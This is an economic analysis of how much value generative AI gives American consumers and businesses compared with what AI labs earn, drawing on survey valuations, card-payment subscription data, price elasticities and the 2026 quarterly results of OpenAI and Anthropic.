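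The growth in the median is more convincing, though its size is also uncertain. The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its main table and $2.27 in two other places, so the median either more than tripled or rose fivefold. People's answers changed less than these multiples suggest. The curve is so flat near the middle that the median roughly triples when ten more people in a hundred refuse a given offer. The shift between the two surveys was about that size, which is too large to be due to sampling chance if the two groups were otherwise alike.

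In curves of the same type fitted to both sets of answers, the share who would refuse $1 rose from about 60% to 73%, while the share who would refuse $400 stayed at about 19%. More casual users had come to see AI as worth something, as one would expect if AI were spreading into everyday life. Because the group that would hold out for hundreds of dollars barely grew, the total value rose less than the rise in the median suggests.

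In the July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion, up 58% from a year earlier, when it was $116 billion, and up from $172 billion in March. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came entirely from new users. The new total implies at least 122 million users, up from 115 million. New users may value AI less than earlier users do, which would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind. The small fall could also be due to chance.

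The average did not keep rising, even though models improved greatly over the same months. When all the tools improve together, a person's answer depends on whether the improvements matter for what that person does. A cook who asks for recipes, for example, gains little from a model's ability to finish a day of programming work by itself.

### Who answers, and what they leave out

People who take surveys on Prolific spend a lot of time online and probably like new software more than most. The researchers partly address this by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from another source, but this doesn't correct for how keen the respondents are. About a quarter of them said that they or their employer paid for an AI tool. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) reports from card records that 2.9% of American consumers, or roughly one AI user in twenty,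 paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Accounts that employers pay for explain part of the difference. The sample probably also has too many enthusiasts, which would push the estimate up because regular use is the strongest predictor of a high valuation.

The estimate may be too low because no real money was involved. In Collis's slides, valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times higher with real money than in hypothetical questions. Nobody knows whether the same is true for chatbots. The estimate could also be too high, since a person actually offered $500 might decide they could manage with ordinary web searches for a month.

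The one-month period could also make the estimate too high or too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that people would want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. A programmer can put off some work for a month, but not for a year. To give up Facebook for a year, however, people asked for only about ten times the monthly amount, perhaps because they expected to find other ways to keep in touch. Someone facing a year without AI might likewise relearn old habits or hire help.

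Respondents may also forget some of the AI they use. Search engines now show AI-written answers at the top of the page, and many companies use chatbots for customer service. People who think only of ChatGPT when they answer will leave out the value of these other uses, so the total would be too low.

The researchers name compulsive use and the loss of expertise as possible harms, and faster scientific discovery as a possible benefit, but their estimate includes none of these. This kind of survey question also can't measure the possible harm of losing a job to AI. About 20% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. A translator with that worry might still want a large sum to give up AI while competitors keep it. That answer would raise the estimated total, with nothing subtracted for the threat to the translator's income.

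### Estimates from other sources

The Stanford figures are widely repeated, so similar numbers in different publications often come from the same surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives the 2025 total as $112 billion with 95 million users, compared with $116 billion and 98.8 million in the paper. Both give a value of $98 per user, but the AI Index offers no independent support for that figure.

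A separate American estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on eight surveys of more than 18,000 Americans and reports that 47% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, saving about six hours a week. According to Telecompaper's *GenAI now used by 75 percent of US adults*, the typical worker who uses AI would need a raise of $2,800 to go without it for a year, and the average raise needed is about $5,600. The first figure is presumably the median and the second the mean.

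These amounts are much higher than Stanford's median of about $138 a year and mean of $1,494. Part of the reason is that CCIA surveyed only people who use AI at work, and those whose employers expect AI-assisted output may feel unable to do their jobs without it. Framing the amount as a raise also brings to mind salary-sized sums, while the Stanford survey offered sums between $1 and $500. The association also represents companies that would like AI to look valuable.

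The CCIA answers are at least consistent with each other. Six hours a week is about 300 hours a year, so the two sums work out to between $9 and $19 per hour saved. That is plausible for workers whose employers get part of the benefit. Neither survey checked its answers against real choices, and their estimates for a worker differ so much that Stanford's $124.50 is best treated as one of several possible estimates.

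Evidence from outside the United States is more limited, and some of it measures only what people spend, which excludes consumer surplus. British consumers, for example, spend more than £1 billion a year on AI products, up from almost nothing in early 2023, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026).

Researchers could get firmer numbers by attaching real consequences to the answers. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants, participants talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then pick one assistant at random. If the participant's bid at least covers the cost of providing the service, the participant gets access at that cost, and otherwise nothing happens. The bid doesn't affect the price, so participants gain nothing by bidding too low, and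 if they bid too high they may pay more than the subscription is worth to them. This design measures willingness to pay for one assistant while the others remain available, so it would give lower values than the Stanford question even if everyone answered both honestly.

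## What households pay, and why competition keeps it low

A household with an AI subscription decides every month whether that chatbot is still worth its price when all the others remain available. Few American households pay for a chatbot. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of consumers were paying for one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (the maker of Grok) in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans that cost $30 a month or less.

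These payments matter more to some labs than to others. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, down from 75% in 2024, but only around 20% of Anthropic's.

### What the card records contain

The records come from the payments company Fiserv and cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. Many people have several cards, so someone who pays for AI with a card outside the data would look like a non-payer. To reduce this problem, the researchers count a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million consumers (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, but he says the company did not direct the work.

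OpenAI had by far the most paying customers, at 2.4% of consumers, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those earning less than $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as those 55 and older.

Other sources give similarly low figures. The bank PNC estimates that about 2% of American households pay for AI tools, most of them $20 a month, according to CBS News. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts the share at 3%. The highest figure, 4.5% of consumers, comes from *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026), published in October. Timing may explain some of the spread, because paid use is growing fast. The share of cardholders who pay for AI roughly doubled in a year, according to *ai goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*,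 by Consumer Edge, a firm that tracks card purchases.

### Who leaves, and when

Egan and colleagues find that the four companies keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, gives the share of new customers who were still paying after each interval:

| Months since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
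|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% |
| 6 | 55% | 40% |
| 12 | 45% | 30% |

Google keeps just over 20% of its subscribers for a year, compared with about 70% for Netflix and Spotify (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*).

OpenAI loses 23% of its new customers within a month, and many people seem to buy a month of ChatGPT to try it. Losses then slow. Between the sixth month and the twelfth, the share still paying falls only from 55% to 45%, or a little over 3% a month, which is close to the first-year average of just under 3% at Netflix and Spotify. Kitson's comparison of established customers is less favourable to the AI companies, which keep roughly 70 to 90% of them, while the streaming services keep about 95%. The period isn't given in the article.

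The early losses also help explain why PNC could describe AI subscriptions as "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. At the rate OpenAI loses subscribers, customers pay for an average of about seven of their first twelve months, so the two sets of data needn't conflict.

Low retention alone doesn't prove that people see the services as interchangeable, because someone who cancels may go to a rival, return to the free version or stop using AI. The timing of switches is better evidence. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying the company with the new model rises by about 25% in that month and 23% in the next. A 25% rise would take the share from 4% to 5%, for example.

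Anthropic's number of paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. Some of the new customers may never have paid for AI before. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, uses app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It finds that major launches tend to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants take users from each other. But people have little reason to drop one free app when they add another, whereas a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

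### Three reasons to pay for a chatbot

To find out how much pricing power the labs have, Egan and colleagues estimate a structural model, a set of equations for how consumers choose and companies set prices, fitted to the observed purchases. It separates a person's taste for AI in general, their taste for one provider in particular, and the extra value of a second subscription on top of the first. The demand side follows a method that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. In simplified form, the value of two subscriptions is

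value of both = value of ChatGPT alone + value of Claude alone + Γ

The services are complements if Γ is positive, meaning each makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it is negative. Suppose a programmer values ChatGPT at $40 a month, Claude at $45, and both together at $55. Γ is then $55 − $85 = −$30. Once the programmer has Claude, adding ChatGPT is worth $10, which is less than its $20 price. If Γ were zero, adding ChatGPT would be worth $40, and the programmer would buy both.

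If many people pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, the two services may be complements, which work well together, or the same people may simply be keen on AI. The difference matters because complements don't compete much on price. A single month of data can't separate these explanations, but records of the same people over many months help. If people who take up Claude then tend to drop ChatGPT, the services are substitutes, however keen those people are on AI.

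Egan and colleagues find that people differ widely in how much they want AI but much less in which provider they prefer. Those who value OpenAI's product also tend to value Anthropic's. IT之家's Chinese-language report on the paper, *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), gives the correlation between the two preferences as 0.89. Paying for more than one service is common but has become less so as the products have started to do the same things, and a second subscription now adds less value than before.

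Even with a correlation of 0.89 between tastes for the two providers, some customers clearly prefer one. If both tastes vary equally from person to person, the difference between someone's two tastes has a standard deviation almost half that of either taste. If a lab could identify the customers who clearly prefer it, it could charge them more.

Customers in the model are also very sensitive to price. The estimated elasticity, the percentage change in demand for each 1% change in price, is about −4.6. Kitson and IT之家 both translate this into a 46% fall in demand if a provider raises its price by 10%. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would keep 540 of them if it raised its price to $22, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to $11,880. But the estimate strictly applies only to small price changes. If the elasticity stayed constant over the full 10% increase,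 demand would fall by about 35%, and the lab would still lose more than a quarter of its revenue.

The exact figure is uncertain. Most subscribers have paid about $20 a month whichever provider they chose, so the records probably contain few price changes to learn from, and the estimate has to rely on the model's assumptions.

It does allow a rough calculation of the markup. According to a standard textbook rule, a company that maximises its current profit sets its price so that

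(price − cost of serving one more customer) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity, ignoring the minus sign

With an elasticity of 4.6, the markup is 22% of the price, or about $4.35 on a $20 subscription. Six to eight million American subscribers would then give the four companies a combined $300 million to $400 million a year to cover everything except the cost of serving them. Anthropic spent at least ten times as much on computing for research and development in 2025. A lab may accept a lower markup for a while to win customers from its rivals, or have a higher one if its subscribers use the product less than it expected.

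### The value of a chatbot and the value of this chatbot

Suppose a translator would pay up to $100 a month for ChatGPT if it were the only chatbot in the world, and $103 for Claude. Having a chatbot is worth at least $100 to the translator, but having Claude instead of ChatGPT is worth only $3. The most that Anthropic can charge depends on what OpenAI charges:

| Price of ChatGPT | Most the translator will pay for Claude | Translator's surplus at that price |
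|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | $103 | $0 |
| $20 | $23 | $80 |
| $2 | $5 | $98 |
| Free | $3 | $100 |

If the free version of ChatGPT is as good as the paid one, Anthropic can charge the translator at most $3, which is how much more its chatbot is worth to her than ChatGPT. That $3 also has to cover the cost of running the model. The translator keeps the other $100 of value because either company can supply it. If both chatbots improve and each becomes worth $400 more, the translator's surplus rises to $500 and Anthropic still can't charge more than $3.

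Real prices are higher than this because free versions limit usage and access to models. A subscriber mainly pays to remove those limits, and the closest alternative is another lab's paid plan, which usually costs about the same.

Data on price sensitivity show that people are reluctant to give up AI but quite willing to change supplier. On the curve fitted to the Stanford survey, raising the sum offered for giving up AI from $20 to $22 lowers the number of people who would rather keep AI by only about 2%. By the card-data estimate, a single provider that raised its price by the same 10% would lose 35 to 46% of its customers. The 2% is rough because it comes from hypothetical answers, but even large errors would not close the gap.

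Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will keep a large share of the surplus from these services unless providers' models come to differ much more in quality.

### Fifty-one million who would refuse $20

The same fitted curve implies that 44% of American users, or about 51 million people, would turn down $20 to give up AI tools for a month. Only about 6 million people in the same age group, 18 to 64, pay for them, based on the 2.9% from the card data. Applied to all American adults, that share is nearly 8 million.

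Free versions probably explain most of the difference. A student might value a free chatbot at $30 a month and the paid version at $38. That student could reasonably refuse $20 a month to give up AI altogether and also decline to pay $20 a month for an upgrade worth $8.

Free versions can't explain everything, though. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a quarter of users reported having a paid plan, which would be about 29 million people nationally. Whether someone has a plan is a fact, so the difference between willingness to accept and willingness to pay can't explain that number either.

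Some of these people have a plan through their employer, and the card data exclude business accounts. Faisal points out that the data may also miss some personal subscriptions, such as those bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. OpenAI's own numbers suggest this could matter. The company has about 50 million subscribers, presumably worldwide (Michigan Public, 2026). If only 2.4% of American adults pay for its products, about one subscriber in eight is American, which seems low for its large, rich home market.

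The rest of the difference probably comes from the enthusiasts in the survey sample, who are presumably more likely to subscribe. The card data undercount payers and the survey probably overcounts them, so the true number of Americans with any paid plan is likely between the two.

If every free version disappeared, the labs would gain fewer than 51 million subscribers. Many people who would refuse $20 to give something up would refuse to pay $20 to get it back, as the Facebook surveys found. Even if all 51 million paid $20 a month, the labs would collect about $12 billion a year, or 7% of the estimated $172 billion of consumer surplus. A single lab that ended its free version would collect much less, because its users could switch to another lab's free version.

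### Developers and the price of tokens

Developers who build products on AI models have even more choice than households. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied developers' purchases on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models through a single interface. The number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025. The most popular model typically held its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

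Models that were state of the art in 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. A lab can therefore maintain its prices by releasing improved models, but it can't keep charging the same price for an old model.

In November 2026, the trade association CCIA also described falling prices and repeated changes in market leader (Jones, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*). CCIA's members would like regulators to see the market as competitive, so its account carries less weight than the sales data.

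Some sales data, however, suggest that customers don't readily switch between AI companies. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model mostly took customers from older Sonnets and barely affected sales of other companies' models on OpenRouter. Programmers in particular seem to have had reasons to stay with Claude that don't show up in benchmark scores. Most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them.

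Demirer and colleagues also estimate that developers' price elasticity is just above one, far lower than the 4.6 for households. The estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model, and few developers rewrite their software because a price changed overnight. They would probably respond much more over a year, so the low estimate doesn't show that they are loyal.

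### Price cuts and open-weight models

Prices for households fell in 2026. Google cut its top AI plan from $250 to $200 a month in May and its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. Meta began testing its first paid AI plans, at $7.99 to $19.99.

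The high elasticity helps explain why labs are tempted to cut prices. By the markup rule, if a $20 subscriber costs less than about $15.65 to serve, a lab can increase its profit by cutting its price, provided its rivals don't follow. If they do, each lab gains few customers and earns less from every subscriber.

Labs also compete by offering more for the same money. Heavy users of Anthropic's $200 plan for programmers could consume $600 to $1,500 worth of computing a month at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Those prices include a profit margin, so the figures overstate Anthropic's costs, but some of these users may well cost the company more than they pay. Yumei Dou, who runs an investment firm, says in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) that flat subscriptions are under pressure because close substitutes hold the price down while each customer uses more.

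Open-weight models also limit prices. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Companies that host the same model sell nearly identical products, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of running it. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December.

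A frontier lab can then charge roughly the price of the open model plus whatever a three-month lead is worth to the customer. The lead is worth almost nothing to a cook who wants recipes, but a programmer who can hand over a task that was out of reach three months ago may gladly pay another $50 a month for it. The lab has to keep spending to stay ahead. If it stopped developing new models while open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, customers could get the equivalent of its best product at close to running cost by the following spring.

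In practice, the limit is looser than the three-month figure suggests. In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of the tokens used on OpenRouter never reached 30%. Customers must have cared about something the benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability or where their data went. Most households have never chosen an open-weight model, so the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini probably do more to hold down what they pay.

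### How the labs could regain pricing power

A lab could escape this competition by building a model that its rivals can't match. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this, since customers who switch quickly to a better model would also pay for one that stayed better. Their data end in April 2026, when the number of Anthropic customers had just tripled and the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models had not yet come out. The New Consumer (2026) reports from card data that Claude has a fraction of ChatGPT's paying users, but each spends much more, and the difference is growing. Many of Claude's paying users are probably programmers, for whom a slightly better model can save hours of work. Anthropic may already have more pricing power over such customers than the average elasticity suggests. But it would have to keep its lead for a long time, since these customers can leave just as quickly when another company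 releases a better model.

Personal data could make leaving harder. In January 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history, as Lisa describes. A chatbot with access to a translator's client list, deadlines and past work is more useful than an equally capable one without that access. If switching would cost the translator the equivalent of $15 a month, the $3 premium in the earlier example becomes $18. Google's low yearly retention is weak evidence against this, because few of the customers in the card data had used the feature for more than three months.

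Google can also bundle AI with storage and other services that people already pay for. That might strengthen Google's position, but OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to persuade people to pay separately for something they already have.

A lab that gained control of the market could charge far more than $20. On the fitted survey curve, about 27 million Americans would refuse $200 to go without AI for a month. If a monopolist could charge them that much, it would collect about $65 billion a year, though people would pay less to keep AI than they would demand to give it up. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) analyses how such a company would set its prices for businesses. The company would typically charge both for access and for each use, and if a government capped one fee, it would raise the other. Workers could lose twice, first when cheap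 AI replaces them and again when the price of AI goes up.

There is little evidence so far that the labs have lasting pricing power over households. They can still earn more from households by signing up more subscribers at today's prices. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, thinks the number of subscribers could quadruple, according to Michigan Public. Two hundred million people paying $20 a month would bring in $48 billion a year, though many would presumably choose cheaper plans. Turley also expects subscribers to remain a minority of ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI intends to keep a free version.

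## What businesses gain, and what OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Businesses supplied roughly 70% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The Stanford surplus estimates cover only individuals, so they leave out most of what businesses gain from the AI they buy.

### Who gains when people use AI at work

Suppose a translation agency pays a translator a fixed salary, and AI lets her do enough extra work to bring the agency another $300 a month. If a survey asks how much she would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, she might say $10, because the tool only makes her day a little easier. The survey then misses almost all of the value. A freelance translator who does the same extra work keeps the $300 herself and might ask for all of it. The survey then captures the whole gain, and adding business gains to the survey total would count the same $300 twice.

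Nearly half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, and we can't tell from their answers which of the two translators they resemble. Adding an estimate of business gains to the $172 billion of consumer surplus would therefore double-count an unknown amount. Some of the benefit also goes to people whom neither figure covers. If agencies compete on price, their clients pay less for translations, even if they have never used a chatbot.

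Businesses should also be easier to charge than households. A student may value a chatbot highly but have no money to pay for it, while an agency that earns another $300 a month from AI can pay for the tool from that money. The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay should be small for a business, since both depend on the profit the tool adds.

### Seven experiments at an online retailer

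Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, measured gains to a company directly. They worked with one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers, which added generative AI to seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer tested each addition by randomly assigning shoppers, or in one case products, to the AI version or the usual one, with the same prices in both groups.

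| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1.8 million shoppers | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | 4.8 million shoppers | Sales up about 2–3% |
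| Marketing messages | Mostly standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million shoppers | Little or none on sales |
| Titles for Google ads | Human-written titles | 1.2 million products | Little or none on sales |
| Contesting payments that buyers try to reverse | Human agents | About 30,000 shoppers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live customer service chats | Agents without translation help | About 200,000 shoppers | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

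The chatbot's 16.3% increase in sales is relative to customers having no help. Human agents might have raised sales just as much, but the retailer kept them for problems after a sale. The gains from AI were much smaller where people or older software already did the job.

Sales rose because more visitors bought something. The average purchase did not get larger, and shoppers did not return more goods or give worse ratings, so the AI doesn't seem to have led them to buy things they didn't want. Shoppers probably got some of the benefit too. Someone who finds the right coat because AI interpreted a query typed in Polish is better off, but may not know AI was involved and so wouldn't mention it in a survey.

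To turn sales into productivity, Fang and colleagues use a standard formula for a company's output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters relative to labour. A is total factor productivity, or how much the company produces from given amounts of capital and labour. The experiments left K and L essentially unchanged, so a 3% rise in sales counts as a 3% rise in A. This assumes that the cost of developing and running the AI is negligible, which is plausible for a company of this size but not for a small shop.

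The four uses with positive effects add up to about $5 in extra sales per consumer per year, if the effects last all year and don't overlap. For a retailer with 200 million buyers, that is about $1 billion. If the retailer keeps 10% of each sale after paying for the goods and delivery, its profit rises by about 50 cents per consumer.

Other businesses may gain less. The retailer's managers chose the uses that looked most promising, and the experiments ran for two months at most. One of the five authors works for the retailer, and two others were consultants to it. Some of the extra sales may also have come from other shops, in which case the economy as a whole gained less than the retailer did. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains once the whole industry adopts AI.

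The retailer trains and runs its own models, so frontier labs probably earned little from any of this. Companies can gain from generative AI without becoming customers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### More code and fewer extra products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

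The unchanged share of pull requests that were reversed suggests that the extra code was no more faulty than before, but it is weaker evidence that the code was useful. A developer told to produce twice as many pull requests can split one change into two, and nobody reverses a change merely because it was unnecessary. Even if the share stays the same, twice as many pull requests means twice as many reversals and twice as many changes to review.

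MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A team with both increases would do about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Some of that extra coding may have made each release better, some may still be waiting for testing and review, and the rest may have been useless. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to try new software and an improvement to an existing program may not attract new users. Still, a 180% rise in coding activity overstates how much more a software company has to sell.

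The labs charge mostly for how much customers use their models. When a programmer's AI agent writes code, the lab earns money for every token, whether or not the code reaches a customer. Revenue can therefore grow faster than the benefit to the companies that pay, at least until they examine their spending closely.

### Complaints about cost

Many companies began to look closely at their AI spending in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

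However, cost savings are only part of what a company can gain. The online retailer's gains came from higher sales while its costs stayed the same, so it would have had no savings to report to Bain. A saving of less than 10% can also be worthwhile if the AI costs less than it saves.

Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This is hard to believe, because that is about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was about $3.9 billion.

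Companies' spending is better evidence than their statements. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, after many of these complaints. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much as they had then.

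The ninefold rise in companies' spending on AI suggests that they expect to benefit from it. But some may be experimenting or afraid of falling behind competitors, and could cut back if the results disappoint. It will take longer to learn whether their expectations were right.

### The third-quarter accounts

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's reached $16.96 billion. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing. OpenAI is still private, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) takes the company's loss figures from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw.

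| | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | – | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | – | −$10.9 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.56 billion | $974 million | about $2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $16.96 billion | −$567 million | about $2.5 billion | 15% |

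The adjusted margin is a company's operating result as a percentage of revenue, excluding certain costs. OpenAI's margin of −109% means that it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding those costs. Its margin improved even though its loss grew, because revenue rose by almost 50% and the loss by only 8%.

Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and donation charges, which explain the roughly $3.1 billion difference between that figure and its operating loss. About $2 billion was for matching employees' donations, so most of the other $1.1 billion was presumably share-based pay.

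The adjusted figures for OpenAI and Anthropic differ by more than $13 billion in a single quarter. This gap is even larger than the one in news reports, which often compare OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss with Anthropic's $567 million, although only one of those figures is adjusted. Each company decides which costs to leave out, so the adjusted figures may not exclude exactly the same ones, but no plausible difference in definitions would close a gap this large.

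Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice. Short-term computing costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. If this computing had cost 12% less, the company would have made a small operating profit even with the donation charge.

The filing also shows that spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in one quarter, according to Sacra's numbers. The increase equals 80% of the additional revenue. Part of it went into developing new models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that each new customer is barely profitable to serve.

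Competition also reduced revenue. Nolan reports that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers kept that money as additional surplus. Without these price cuts, the same usage would have increased revenue by 52% instead of 47%.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on its financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

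### Sales through cloud partners

The two revenue figures also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. That share is about 20% of the price, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller, while Anthropic treats itself as the seller, and accounting rules allow both.

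When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. This raises its reported revenue but not its profit, so its profit margin looks lower. Suppose a customer pays $1, the cloud company keeps 30 cents, and running the model costs Anthropic 50 cents. Anthropic earns 20 cents whichever way it counts, but its margin is 20% if it reports $1 of revenue and 29% if it reports 70 cents.

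The way Anthropic counts sales through partners can't easily explain its lead. Even if it counted only 20 cents of every dollar of those sales, more than half of its revenue would have to come through partners before its total fell to OpenAI's $10 billion. The counting method doesn't change OpenAI's loss in dollars.

The whole dollar is the right figure for measuring the gap between value and revenue, because that is what the customer paid. OpenAI's $10 billion therefore understates what customers spend on its models. The smaller figure is closer to what a lab has left to spend.

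### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has sold mainly to businesses for some time. PitchBook (2026) put businesses' share of its revenue at 80% in June. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. These customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and spent an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers spent an average of $230, roughly the price of a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

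Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them moved to another lab, Anthropic would lose as much revenue as if millions of households cancelled their subscriptions.

Consumers still supplied most of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now supplied more revenue than consumers, as IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) reports. She had earlier expected business revenue to match consumer revenue only at the end of the year. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that businesses supplied more than half of revenue, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

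OpenAI's business revenue grew 32% in July alone, faster than its consumer revenue, though reports disagree on how much faster. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue grew 20% that month, while 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”*, gives 20% as the growth of the whole company. If 杨 is right, consumer revenue grew by only about 10%.

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to twelve months) leveled off in the autumn. It passed $40 billion in August, about twice its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), it reached about $50 billion at the end of September and was still at about that level at the end of November. The same article reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's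 projections.

The next quarterly figure could easily fail to show this. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than in the third quarter. It could therefore report 25% growth for the fourth quarter even if its revenue had not grown since September.

Two flat months are not much evidence of a lasting slowdown. OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, so customers may be using more while paying the same. The labs' revenue also tends to jump when they release a better model. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. Anthropic also had a slowdown in the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others.

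### Comparing value with revenue again

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare $172 billion of American surplus with Gartner's figure of $14.2 billion in revenue, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The Gartner figure is worldwide and out of date, and it includes what businesses pay, while the surplus covers only individuals.

The ratio is much larger when revenue includes only what American consumers pay than when it includes revenue from all customers. At $20 a month, the roughly 6 million subscribers implied by the card records pay about $1.4 billion a year. The 29 million implied by the survey, some of them on plans that employers pay for, would bring in about $7 billion.

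| Surplus of American users | Revenue per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $172 billion | $14.2 billion: the Gartner forecast | 12 |
| $172 billion | $1.4 billion: American subscribers in the card records | About 120 |
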